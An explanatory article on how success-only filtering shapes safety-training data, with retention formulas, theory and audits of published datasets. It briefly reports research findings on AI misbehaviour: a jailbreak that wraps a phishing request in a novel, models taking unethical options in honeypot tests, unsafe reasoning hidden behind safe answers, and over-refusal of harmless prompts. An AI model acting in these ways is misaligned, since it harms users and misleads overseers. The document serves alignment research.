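# What Success-Only Filtering Removes from Alignment Training Data

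## How models are trained on their own successes

Success-only filtering is a way of making training data for language models. The model attempts each prompt several times, an automatic check identifies the bad attempts, and the developer discards them and trains the model on the rest. The method comes from game playing and mathematics, where a program can check whether the model won or answered correctly. Developers now also use it for alignment, the work of making a model behave as they intend. For example, they may want a model to refuse harmful requests without over-refusal, which means refusing harmless ones.

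Suppose a developer wants a model to withstand adversarial prompts, which people write to make a model behave in a way its developer wants to prevent. One such prompt asks for a working phishing email, supposedly as research for a novel. The model answers five times. Four answers contain a usable email and the fifth is a one-line refusal. Only the refusal passes a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, so the prompt enters the training set with that answer attached. The developer doesn't want the model to copy the four discarded answers, but they were the only record of how this model goes wrong on this prompt. A real novelist could also get a better reply than the refusal that was kept. If the fifth answer had failed too, the training set would not have included the prompt at all.

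### The training loop

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Sample k attempts at each prompt. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. Apply the success criterion, the check that decides whether an attempt stays.
4. Train the model on the attempts that pass.
5. Return to step 2 with the newly trained model, or stop after one round.

A trajectory is one complete attempt, including any written-out reasoning and calls to outside tools. The acceptance rate α(x) is the probability that one sampled attempt at prompt x passes. One of the five attempts at the phishing prompt passed, which gives a rough estimate of 0.2. Coverage is the share of prompts, or of good kinds of answer, with at least one example in the training set. Self-training is the general term for training a model on outputs that it or an earlier copy of it produced. Lambert (2026)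 reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that successful implementations use 10 to 30 or more attempts per prompt (k). Some recent systems use only four or five.

Step 4 normally means supervised fine-tuning: the developer adjusts an already trained model so that the kept texts become more probable. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, write the target of this training as

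p⁺(y | x) = p(y | x) · φ(x, y) / α(x)

p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and φ is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails. The filter sets the probability of every failing answer to zero and multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, which is five when α(x) is 0.2. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, derives the same target one word at a time and proves that a model that matched it exactly would never succeed less often than before. This guarantee covers only passing the criterion, whatever it measures, and the proof assumes that success always has some chance, however small. Where α(x) is zero, no answer passes and the formula divides by zero.

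Reinforcement learning uses failed attempts as well as successful ones. It gives each attempt a numerical reward, and common versions compare that reward with the average for the same prompt. The five phishing answers would get rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.2. The refusal then counts as +0.8 and each unsafe answer as −0.2, so training directly makes the unsafe answers less likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the refusal alone makes them less likely only by making the refusal more likely. If all five attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero, so these versions of reinforcement learning get no training signal from the prompt either.

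### Early versions, 2017 to 2022

Expert iteration is the oldest well-known form of this training. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A slow search program ran 10,000 simulations per move to find strong play, a neural network learned to imitate its choices, and the network then guided the next round of search. Unlike in later methods, the search supplies a move for every position in the dataset, so no position is dropped for lack of a success.

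*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to language models, using an answer key in place of the search. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question. The researchers keep the reasoning that ends in the correct answer, fine-tune the original model on it, and use the resulting model to generate the next round, repeating until performance levels off. At first the loop stalled because problems the model could not solve gave no training signal, so the researchers supplied the correct answers to those problems as hints. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) then scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger.

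Rejection-sampling fine-tuning reduces the loop to a single round of sampling, filtering and supervised training. Lambert explains that the name comes from a statistical technique for drawing samples from a distribution that one can evaluate but not sample directly.

### Where developers use it now

The single-round version has become routine. Russo lists Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, among the models trained with it. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call it a standard method for training agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They trace it to a 2023 paper on mathematical reasoning by Zheng Yuan and colleagues.

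Three agent systems from the second half of 2026 use this kind of filtering. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains models to answer weather questions. An attempt qualifies only if its answer earns full credit and the server has logged a call to the tool that the question requires. A 4-billion-parameter model met both conditions in 31.7% of attempts, and a 27-billion-parameter model did so in 55.0%. In *ActICL* (2026), models gather context with tools before they answer, and filtering leaves each model with about 4,000 of its own fully correct trajectories. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) applies the filter between two stages of reinforcement learning. It samples four attempts per query and favours queries on which the attempts agree.

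Alignment data goes through the same procedure with a different check at step 3. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 50,000 prompts from a collection that includes adversarial ones, had a 70-billion-parameter model answer each five times, and kept a prompt only if a safety classifier judged all five answers safe. About 40,000 prompts remained. They trained smaller models on the result, so this is filtering without self-training. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a loop like STaR's, with a classifier that kept refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to benign ones. Lee and colleagues generated answers from a frozen copy of the model they were about to train, prompted that copy to refuse the harmful requests, and kept the answers a classifier labeled safe.

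In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) filtered about 10,000 transcripts of honeypot scenarios, which are tests that offer the model an unethical way to reach its assigned goal. They instructed a language model to check that the assistant had not taken the unethical option. They also tried filtering by the score of a preference model, which learns from comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer. Most of this work was experimental, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only Anthropic production models that trained on this kind of scenario.

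### Why success is harder to define for alignment

Mathematics problems come with answer keys, and coding tasks come with test suites. For tasks that have neither, *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two substitutes, the majority vote among a model's own answers and the model's own confidence. Neither helps much when the fault lies in the model's usual behaviour. Four of the five phishing answers agreed with one another, so a majority vote would have favoured them.

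Many alignment questions have no single right answer. Lambert contrasts asking who the president of the United States is with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. A preference model can score the poems, but its score is a stand-in for what people want.

Refusals complicate filtering further because the same refusal can be a success on a harmful prompt and a failure on a benign one. The check that Wu and colleagues use accounts for this, but it works only if the classifier can tell harmful requests from benign ones. A check for safety alone passes any refusal. Lee and colleagues apply this kind of check to benign prompts, so unnecessary refusals could get through. This seems to have done little harm in their case, as the seven models they trained refused between 0.4% and 6.4% of harmless test prompts.

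Even people struggle to label the data. When Jiang and colleagues collected 360 answers from six reasoning models to harmful requests, they set aside 88 as too ambiguous to call safe or unsafe. On the 272 clearer answers that remained, four automatic checkers matched the human labels between 70% and 88% of the time. Reasoning models also write out their thinking before they answer, and on one set of harmful prompts, 22.4% of the responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe final answer. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps those responses, so the model trains on the unsafe reasoning.

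In the honeypot experiment, even a simple filtering criterion gave a disappointing result. Every transcript that Kutasov and colleagues kept showed an assistant declining a temptation much like those in the test, yet training on them lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by preference-model score did worse, which the team attributes to the preference model being a poor judge of appropriate behaviour in such scenarios. The language-model judge checked what the assistant did, so an assistant that overlooked the unethical option would pass as easily as one that considered and rejected it.

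### What the filter takes away

Suppose the criterion were perfect. Throwing away everything that fails it would still cost the developer something, and the losses come in three forms.

Whole prompts disappear when none of their attempts passes. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a training method for robots and similar systems, makes this an explicit rule: it sorts prompts into easy, uncertain and hard, and leaves the hard ones, those with no correct attempt, out of its fine-tuning set. The selection rule matters as much as the model does. Under the all-five rule in *SafeChain*, the phishing prompt would have gone despite its one safe answer. Lambert works through a small example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt covers all five. Keeping the five highest scores overall gives one prompt two examples and another none, because that prompt's best answer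 scored 0.6 and the cut fell at 0.7. (Ranking within each prompt has its own price, since the best of four bad answers gets in.)

The missing prompts are not a random sample, so the filter introduces selection bias, meaning that the rule for keeping data makes the kept data differ from the data wanted. *GR-SAP* (2026), a method for preserving a model's safety through later fine-tuning, treats requests that draw unsafe answers as the difficult cases at the boundary of what the model handles safely. It assumes the model has little left to learn from requests it already answers safely. Sick and colleagues go further in their work on general reasoning and discard problems that the model already answers correctly on every attempt. A success-only filter tends to do the opposite, keeping the prompts the model already handles well and dropping those it most needs for training.

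Success-only filtering removes failed attempts even when their prompt stays in the data. The four phishing emails would have shown the developer that a fictional framing gets past this model. The best count of discarded attempts comes from coding agents, in a case where one model was trained on another's output. Slinko and colleagues report that success-only filtering discarded about 61% of some 25,000 trajectories. Much of the discarded work was sound. In a hand check of 20 trajectories, mistakes made up at most 24% of the steps, even in failed runs.

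The loss of uncommon kinds of good answer is the hardest to notice, because every prompt may still have an example and every example may be fine. In the formula above, the filter scales all passing answers equally and so preserves their proportions, but real datasets hold only a handful of samples for each prompt. If the model has a 1% chance of writing the novelist's scene well without including a usable email, five attempts will contain such an answer about one time in twenty. Otherwise, the plain refusal will take its place. Tie-breaking rules narrow the selection further. *Zephyrus-R1* keeps at most two trajectories per question and prefers those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. An attempt in which the model breaks its own code and repairs it is eligible, but it is dropped whenever two clean runs are available. When the loop repeats, each round samples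 from a model trained on the previous selection, and the narrowing can build towards mode collapse, in which a few kinds of answer crowd out the rest.

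## Calculating what a filter will remove

Before training, a developer can estimate how many prompts a filter will drop. The estimate requires each prompt's acceptance rate α, the number of attempts k and the rule that decides which attempts stay. It also assumes the attempts are independent, which holds when the model answers the same prompt from scratch each time.

### What each rule keeps

The most permissive rule keeps every attempt that passes. Each attempt passes with probability α, so a prompt with k attempts contributes kα examples on average. The phishing prompt, with five attempts and an acceptance rate of 0.2, would contribute one example on average.

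An average of one example doesn't guarantee one. An attempt fails with probability 1 − α, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − α)^k, so the chance of keeping at least one example is

1 − (1 − α)^k

For the phishing prompt this comes to 67%, so the filter would remove the prompt in about one of every three runs of the procedure. Averaging the formula over many prompts gives pass@k, the share of prompts on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

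The strictest rule, used in *SafeChain*, keeps a prompt only if every attempt passes. A prompt survives this rule with probability α^k, which is about 1 in 3,000 for the phishing prompt. Extra attempts therefore raise coverage when one success is enough but lower it when every attempt must pass.

### An example with 10,000 prompts

This example uses an invented set of 10,000 prompts with five attempts at each. The filter accepts 95% of attempts at the 6,000 plain requests, 40% at the 3,000 prompts that disguise a harmful request, and 2% at the 1,000 hard adversarial prompts.

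| Kind of prompt | Prompts | α | Examples if every success stays | Prompts with at least one success | Prompts with five successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6,000 | 0.95 | 28,500 | 6,000 | 4,643 |
| Disguised | 3,000 | 0.40 | 6,000 | 2,767 | 31 |
| Hard adversarial | 1,000 | 0.02 | 100 | 96 | 0 |

Hard prompts start as 10% of the set but supply 0.3% of the training examples if the filter keeps every success. Keeping one success per prompt raises their share to 1.1%, because easy prompts can no longer contribute five examples each. The all-five rule removes the hard prompts completely and cuts the disguised ones from 30% of the set to 0.7%.

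Most of the prompts lost to filtering are hard adversarial ones, which the overall totals don't show. Across the whole set, 69% of attempts pass and 89% of prompts have at least one success. The filter removes the other prompts, about 1,137 in all, and 904 of them are hard adversarial prompts. Of the 96 hard prompts that remain, about 92 have exactly one example, so the model sees only one way of answering each of those.

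Even a group's average acceptance rate can mislead. Suppose the disguised prompts average 0.40 because the model always handles 1,200 of them and never handles the other 1,800. Keeping every success still yields 6,000 examples, the same as if every prompt had a rate of 0.40. But the number of prompts with at least one success is 1,200 instead of 2,767, and the number with five successes is 1,200 instead of 31. For the same reason, we can't infer individual acceptance rates from a total. About 80% of prompts survived the all-five rule in *SafeChain*, which would happen if every prompt had an acceptance rate of 0.956, or if the model were always safe on four-fifths of the prompts and never safe on the rest.

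The calculation therefore needs acceptance rates for single prompts or narrow groups, and five attempts are too few to measure these well. A prompt with α = 0.02 fails all five attempts 90% of the time, so it looks the same as a prompt the model can never handle. With 100 attempts, it fails them all only 13% of the time. A developer could run 100 attempts per prompt on a small random sample before choosing a rule for the full set.

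### What imitating successes does in theory

In the example, success-only filtering looks like a poor way to improve a model on hard prompts. Russo's guarantee that exact imitation never lowers the success rate seems to support the opposite conclusion. The guarantee follows from a theorem about what imitation optimizes.

The theorem concerns a policy, the rule by which a model or other agent chooses its next action. For a language model, the action a is the next word or word fragment, and the situation s is the prompt plus the text so far. Write π₀(a | s) for the probability that the original model takes action a. Let V(s) be the chance that an attempt now at s will end up passing, and Q(s, a) the same chance once the model has taken action a. Among successful attempts, the actions follow the success-conditioned policy

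π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

An action that doubles the usual chance of success becomes twice as likely. An action that always leads to failure disappears, and one that the original model never took still has zero probability.

Russo proves that this policy solves an optimization problem. Among all policies within a certain distance of the original, it has the largest improvement in success rate, as estimated by assuming that small changes in the policy hardly alter which situations come up. The distance is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

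χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ (π(a | s) − π₀(a | s))² / π₀(a | s)

Because of the division by π₀, it costs a lot to shift probability onto actions that the original model rarely took. Dropping an action costs much less. Well-known reinforcement learning methods such as PPO also limit how far a model moves in one update, but there an engineer chooses the limit. Here the limit comes from the data, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

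I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / mean of Q(s, a))²

The mean and standard deviation are taken over actions drawn from the original model. Action-influence is high when the choice of action greatly changes the chance of success, and zero when every action has the same chance. The full constraint averages the distance and the action-influence over the situations that arise in successful attempts.

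In every situation, three quantities are equal: the action-influence, the χ² distance between the old and new policies, and the relative gain in success from letting the new policy choose one action. The policy therefore never changes by more than the gain in success, which is why Russo calls the method conservative.

This caution can leave almost all of the possible improvement unused. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. One pays out with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the original policy picks each half the time, for a success rate of 0.5. Among successful plays, 49.5% used the worse machine and 50.5% the better one. A player who copies those proportions succeeds with probability

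0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

Always choosing the better machine would give 0.505, so imitation closes 1% of the gap. The action-influence is (0.005 / 0.5)² = 0.0001, which matches the relative gain.

The equality also lets developers check how much the training has achieved by comparing the old and new models' next-word probabilities on the successful attempts they already have, without generating or grading anything new. If the probabilities have barely moved, the training has achieved little. In a mixed set, it makes sense to compare them separately for each kind of prompt, because hard prompts supply so few successes that they hardly affect the average.

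### Why hard prompts lose out in practice

The bandit gained little because chance decided the result after the player had chosen. A check on finished text can give the same answer the same verdict every time. If we treat a whole answer as one action, Q is 1 for a passing answer and 0 for a failing one, and the action-influence is (1 − α)/α. For a hard prompt with α = 0.02, this is a relative gain of 49, which multiplies the success rate by 50, from 0.02 to 1.

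The same holds for any acceptance rate above zero, so in theory one round of exact imitation would fix all 1,000 hard prompts in the example. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that, for a wider family of training methods, a flexible enough model trained to the optimum also puts all its probability on correct answers. The theorem is consistent with the table because it describes the training target, which the samples in the table only approximate. Real training falls short of that target in several ways.

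With only five attempts per prompt, 904 of the hard prompts have no example to imitate. Davis and Recht describe a version of rejection sampling that averages over the correct answers to each prompt and skips prompts that have none. It approximately maximizes the logarithm of each prompt's success probability, and more samples improve the approximation. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026) shows that under this scheme a prompt contributes, on average, a fraction 1 − (1 − α)^k of the full training signal it would have under exact imitation. This is the retention formula again. If every kept example counts equally instead, prompts with more successes count for more, and the fraction is α. At the start of training, a hard prompt in the example would therefore get 9.6% of its full signal under the first scheme and 2% under the second. A plain prompt would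 get at least 95% under either.

This difference matters in mathematics, though nobody has shown the same for alignment filters. Tajwar and colleagues trained two models on about 50,000 maths problems, with 16 attempts at each, using reinforcement learning that divides by the number of successes. Compared with GRPO, a standard method that gives hard problems less weight, their method found at least one correct answer to a larger share of the training problems. In seven of eight comparisons, it also achieved a higher pass@k than both the original model and the GRPO-trained model. In a maze task, it did better with 4 attempts per maze than another common method did with 128.

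Giving hard prompts more and more weight doesn't always help, however. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) analyses methods ranging from ordinary reinforcement learning, which scales a prompt's update by the share of attempts that succeed, to methods that amplify rare successes. An update based on one success in many attempts is noisy, and a hard prompt may respond only weakly to training. The best weighting depends on the noise, the strength of that response, and how the developer measures performance. Zheng's argument is mathematical and includes a stylized example but no experiment.

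**Imperfect fitting.** Training only approximates the target. Russo shows that if the trained model's average loss on successful attempts is Δ above the best possible, its success rate differs from the ideal by at most √(MΔ/2). M corrects for differences between the situations in the training data and those that arise in use. Russo sets M to 1 for text generation, since nothing random happens between one word and the next. This is right for a single prompt but not for a mixed set, because the prompt is drawn at random and successes come mostly from easy prompts.

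In the 10,000-prompt example, this matters even with unlimited samples. Suppose a model learns the plain and disguised prompts perfectly and learns nothing about the hard ones. Its excess loss on each hard example is ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9. Because hard prompts supply only 0.3% of the successes, the average excess loss is just 0.011, so the training loss looks almost perfect. With M = 1, the formula would limit the shortfall from the ideal success rate to 7.5 percentage points, but the true shortfall is 9.8 points. The correct M for this set is 34.6 (the overall acceptance rate of 0.692 divided by 0.02), which loosens the bound to 44 points.

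All the prompts train the same network, so an example of one kind changes the model's behaviour on the others. This could help if refusing plainly harmful requests carries over to disguised ones, or hurt if thousands of easy examples overwrite what a hundred hard ones teach. The theory gives little basis for predicting which will happen. Zheng's analysis treats each prompt as if it had its own parameters, and Davis and Recht say the practical effect of reweighting several questions is hard to guess. The retention formulas therefore describe the training set, and predicting the trained model's weaknesses requires more evidence.

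Exact imitation of the outputs that pass a check trains the model to pass it every time, even if the check uses the wrong criterion. Suppose that on the phishing prompt the model writes a usable email 80% of the time, refuses 19% of the time and writes a good scene without a usable email 1% of the time. A safety classifier passes the refusals and the scenes. After exact imitation, the model never writes a usable email, but it refuses 95% of the time and writes a good scene only 5% of the time. If the developer wanted the scene, the success rate has risen from 1% to 5%, whereas filtering for good scenes would have raised it to 100%.

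Russo has a general formula for this. Imitating attempts that pass a substitute criterion yields the following fraction of the gain available from the true one:

√(Ĩ / I) × correlation between the two criteria

Ĩ is the action-influence under the substitute. The correlation measures whether the same actions do well under both. In the phishing example, the fraction is about 4%. If the correlation is negative, training makes the model worse at what the developer wants.

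### When successes are lucky

A long-standing objection to imitating successes is that some of them are flukes. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied models that predict the next action from the situation and a desired score. In their simplest example, one action always earns a reward of 1 and two others are gambles, and all three appear equally often in the training data. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the attempts that earned exactly 1 came from this gamble. A model that imitates those attempts therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the safe action would earn 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because selecting on the reward removes the attempts in which the same gamble lost.

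Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a model trained this way can consistently achieve its target outcome only if selecting for that outcome leaves the environment's random behaviour unchanged. Selecting winning gambles fails this condition because the gamble always wins in the selected data.

They found the same problem in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where a player earned 1 for building a tile worth 128 and nothing otherwise. A model conditioned on winning won 57% of its games at best, and training it on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve it. Their own method won 81%. It groups attempts so that the grouping carries no information about luck, then uses each group's average score as the target.

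The objection does not apply to a single written answer graded by a consistent check, because chance does not affect the result once the model has chosen its words. It does apply to agents whose tools sometimes fail, to conversations with unpredictable users and to judges that give different verdicts on the same text. Suppose an agent that edits databases makes a backup first half the time, and passes 99% of the time with a backup and 90% without. In 48% of the attempts that success-only filtering keeps, the agent skipped the backup. A model that imitated those attempts exactly would succeed 94.7% of the time, up from 94.5%, and would skip the backup almost as often as before.

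People often cite *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) for the same objection, but it mainly analyses methods that relabel each attempt as a success at whatever goal it happened to reach, then pool the data from all goals. Pooling mixes in actions that the model took while pursuing other goals. In one example with two tasks and no change of situation, this lowers performance by about 13%. Correcting for the pooling improved performance by a median of only 3% on an existing set of benchmark tasks, but this rose to 149% when the researchers skewed the mix of actions and to 62% when they skewed the mix of goals. With one fixed goal there is nothing to pool, and Eysenbach and colleagues show that exact updates then reach the best policy for that goal. A filter that discards failures without relabelling them falls under this safer case, provided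 that it applies one definition of success throughout.

Russo replies to the luck objection that such failures come from a mismatch between the success criterion and the real objective. In the gambling example, if success means earning exactly 1, the original policy succeeds 50% of the time and the imitating policy 83% of the time, so training improved what it selected for. The imitating policy did badly on average reward because the criterion ignored the size of the losses. Russo makes the same point with 100 slot machines, one of which pays well and steadily while the others are mediocre and volatile. If a play counts as a success when it pays above a moderately high threshold, filtering picks out the steady machine. If the threshold is too high, filtering favours the volatile machines, whose occasional large payouts clear it, and performance drops below where it began.

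*The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning*, an independent blog post by ml-notes, proves that training on successes can't lower the success rate when rewards are pass-or-fail. The post was meant to show that such training can backfire in random environments. For a single choice, if action i has probability πᵢ and success rate qᵢ, the new success rate is Σπᵢqᵢ² divided by Σπᵢqᵢ. This is never lower than the old rate, Σπᵢqᵢ, because a variance can't be negative. The guarantee fails for graded rewards with a cut-off. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose an action that always earns 0.1 or a gamble that earns +1 or −1 with equal chance. A threshold above 0.1 keeps only the gamble's wins, so the trained model always gambles and its average reward falls from 0.05 to 0.

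The reply is convincing about harm, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. In 2048, the criterion and the objective were both winning, and the imitating model still fell well short of what was possible. Russo's guarantee allows this because it compares the new policy with the one that produced the data. For alignment, the backup example shows why a small improvement may be too little. If a missing backup occasionally destroys a customer's records, a pass-or-fail check also counts that as one failure, no worse than a typing error, so the criterion again doesn't match the objective.

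In theory, repeating the procedure eventually removes the lucky habits. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated exact imitation converges to the best policy available among the actions the original model sometimes took, even in random environments. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) note in *Dichotomy of Control* that earlier work had found cases in which similar training never converges. The methods in those cases learn to aim at many scores or goals, whereas Brun and Sun's proof covers a single measure of success.

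Convergence can be very slow. Each round multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their success rates. The database agent would need 49 rounds to make backups 99% of the time, and the two-armed bandit would need 230 rounds to choose the better machine that often. For tasks with many steps, Brun and Sun's upper limit on the number of rounds can grow much faster, though they note that typical cases may converge sooner. More rounds don't help where the original model has no chance of success, and their proof has to exclude these situations.

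## Finding which prompts are missing

The retention formulas estimate how many prompts a filter will remove. To find out which ones, a developer has to compare the prompt set before and after filtering. This is simple, but the developer has to record every prompt before the first attempt, because a pipeline that saves only successes has no record of the prompts it removed.

### The prompt audit

The audit has four steps.

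1. Save every prompt before sampling, with its source and labels for difficulty, harm type, attack style, language and length.
2. For each prompt, record how many attempts the model made, how many passed, and why the filter discarded each of the others.
3. For each label, compare its share of the prompts before and after filtering, and count the training examples per prompt.
4. Repeat the comparison for combinations of labels, such as harmless requests written in a particular attack style.

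Jiang and colleagues published enough figures on *SafeChain* for a partial audit. They started with 12,500 prompts of each of four types, or 25% each.

| Type of prompt | Before | After | Share that survived | Share of final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain benign | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88.4% | 27.6% |
| Plain harmful | 12,500 | 8,591 | 68.7% | 21.5% |
| Adversarial benign | 12,500 | 11,056 | 88.4% | 27.6% |
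| Adversarial harmful | 12,500 | 9,297 | 74.4% | 23.2% |

Harmful prompts account for 71% of the losses. More of these were plain requests than adversarial ones, the reverse of what the invented 10,000-prompt example assumed. Either the model handles adversarial requests more safely, or the safety classifier misses more of the harm in its answers to them. The counts are consistent with both explanations. They probably don't give exact survival rates either, because the total is exactly 40,000 and the two benign counts are identical, which suggests that the researchers trimmed the set to size after filtering.

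Totals by type also hide large differences between prompts. When Jiang and colleagues tested the same 70-billion-parameter model on 60 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongReject, 60% of its answers were safe, and a third of the prompts drew five safe answers out of five. If every prompt had the same 60% chance of drawing a safe answer each time, only 8% would have drawn five. The model must have been far safer on some requests than on others.

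The difficulty label should come from human ratings or a separate batch of attempts, not from the attempts that the filter judges. If "hard" means that all five of those attempts failed, every hard prompt is missing by definition.

A classifier can label prompts by harm type. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used one to sort the prompts in a safety dataset and found that only 524 of its 35,175 harmful prompts concerned self-harm. These requests call for a supportive reply, and a flat refusal may do damage. A filter that removed a few hundred of them would barely change the totals, but the model would lose most of its examples of supportive replies to such requests.

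Recording the reason for each removal can show what a dataset lacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes filtering two older collections of paired answers, in which annotators had marked one answer as better. The filter kept a pair only if the better answer was safe and the worse one unsafe, which left 16% of the pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 8% of those from HH-RLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF was short of safe answers. Its annotators had chosen the safer of two answers even when both were harmful, so 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe. HH-RLHF was short of unsafe answers, with 87% of the rejected answers being safe, because "worse" often meant less helpful.

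A filter can leave a style of prompt in the data but remove its harmless examples. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, used numbered templates to turn texts into prompts. The researchers dropped ten templates from the safe half of their data because too many of the safe prompts in those templates drew responses that a classifier scored as harmful. If the same templates stay in the unsafe half, a model could learn to treat their wording as a sign of harm and refuse innocent requests phrased that way. Finding this gap requires counting prompts by template and safety label together, because counting by either one alone would not reveal it.

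### Hard problems in mathematics data

The fullest published audit of this kind appears in *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which examined MetaMathQA, then one of the most effective training sets for mathematical reasoning. Part of MetaMathQA consists of new model-written answers to the training questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems that people have rated from Level 1 to Level 5. Level 5 had the most original questions, but after sampling and filtering, 51.1% of them had no new correct answer, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the examples.

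Tong and colleagues blame the bias on the usual practice of making the same number of attempts at every question. The bias was milder on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, because a model can answer most of them correctly within a few attempts.

Most hard questions were still within reach. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, found at least one correct answer to 90% of a 500-problem test sample when it made a little over 100 attempts at each. With many more attempts, the figure passed 99%. (An answer key can't tell a sound solution from a lucky one, and hundreds of attempts give luck more chances.)

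The researchers therefore replaced the fixed number of attempts with a target number of correct answers, using two rules. *Uniform* samples answers to each question until 40 are correct. *Prop2Diff*, short for "proportional to difficulty", raises the target with the share of attempts that fail. The hardest questions get up to 192 correct answers, and every question gets at least one. Both rules cap the number of attempts.

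At an acceptance rate of α, collecting n successes takes n/α attempts on average, so 40 correct answers at α = 0.02 take about 2,000 attempts. With a limit of 2,048 attempts per question, over 90% of questions reached the *Uniform* target, using about 5 million attempts in total. Reaching the same share for *Prop2Diff* required a limit of at least 8,000 per question and more than 15 million attempts in total. For the final datasets, Tong and colleagues raised the share above 95%, which took about 150 million attempts and the equivalent of 160 days on one A100 GPU.

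They then trained four base models on each dataset and on a third that used ordinary filtering. All three datasets had about 590,000 examples, and the same model wrote the new answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Ordinary filtering | *Uniform* | *Prop2Diff* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
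| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The gains were largest where ordinary filtering had removed the most. On the MATH test, *Prop2Diff* raised accuracy by almost 7 points for the first two models. On GSM8K it lowered accuracy for all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 points, probably because adding hard questions to a dataset of fixed size leaves less room for easy ones. The two stronger models gained only about a point on average. Tong and colleagues suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from the questions and would benefit more from new questions than from new answers.

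In another test, the researchers took ordinary filtered data and made sure that every question had at least one model-written answer. This closed the coverage gap but did little to improve accuracy on MATH. A single example helped much more with easy questions. In small *Prop2Diff* datasets, guaranteeing one answer per question raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points. Coverage can therefore reach 100% while hard prompts still have too few examples to learn from, which is why the audit also counts examples per prompt.

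### Safety training on prompts the model already handles

The closest evidence from alignment is an experiment by Lee and colleagues. They sampled five answers per prompt from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and applied the all-five rule from *SafeChain*. They then trained the model on one randomly chosen answer to each surviving prompt. To measure the effect, they averaged four failure rates, three for harmful answers on different sets of harmful prompts and one for refusals on a set of harmless prompts. The average rose from 19.6% before training to 21.3% after it. When they first instructed the model to refuse the harmful prompts, the average fell to 4.5%.

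The paper attributes the first result to the all-five rule's bias towards prompts the model already answers safely. But the rise was only 1.7 points, so the training may have had no effect.

The difference came from an instruction called refusal steering. Lee and colleagues put two sentences before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes its reasoning and a refusal. A safety classifier checks the answer, and the training example pairs that answer with the original prompt, without the instruction. Benign prompts get no instruction. The idea is that a model can often recognise a harmful request but answers it anyway because it has been trained to follow instructions.

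With steering, the filter rejected only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmful prompts, but 12.9% of those from a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. On the smallest Qwen3 model, the wording of the steering instruction mattered more than its position. A plain order to refuse worked about equally well before or after the request, and better than asking the model to assess the risks or examine the user's intent.

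Lee and colleagues also analyse how far each kind of training data pulls a model from its original behaviour. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. Let p be the original model, p⁺ its own passing answers in their natural proportions, and r any other distribution made up only of passing answers. Then

KL(r ‖ p) = −ln α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

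The first term is the minimum distance needed to pass the filter, which is 1.6 for the phishing prompt with α = 0.2. The second term is zero only when r equals p⁺. The model's own passing answers therefore require less change than any others that pass the filter. A teacher model's answers add to the distance unless the teacher gives the same answers in the same proportions.

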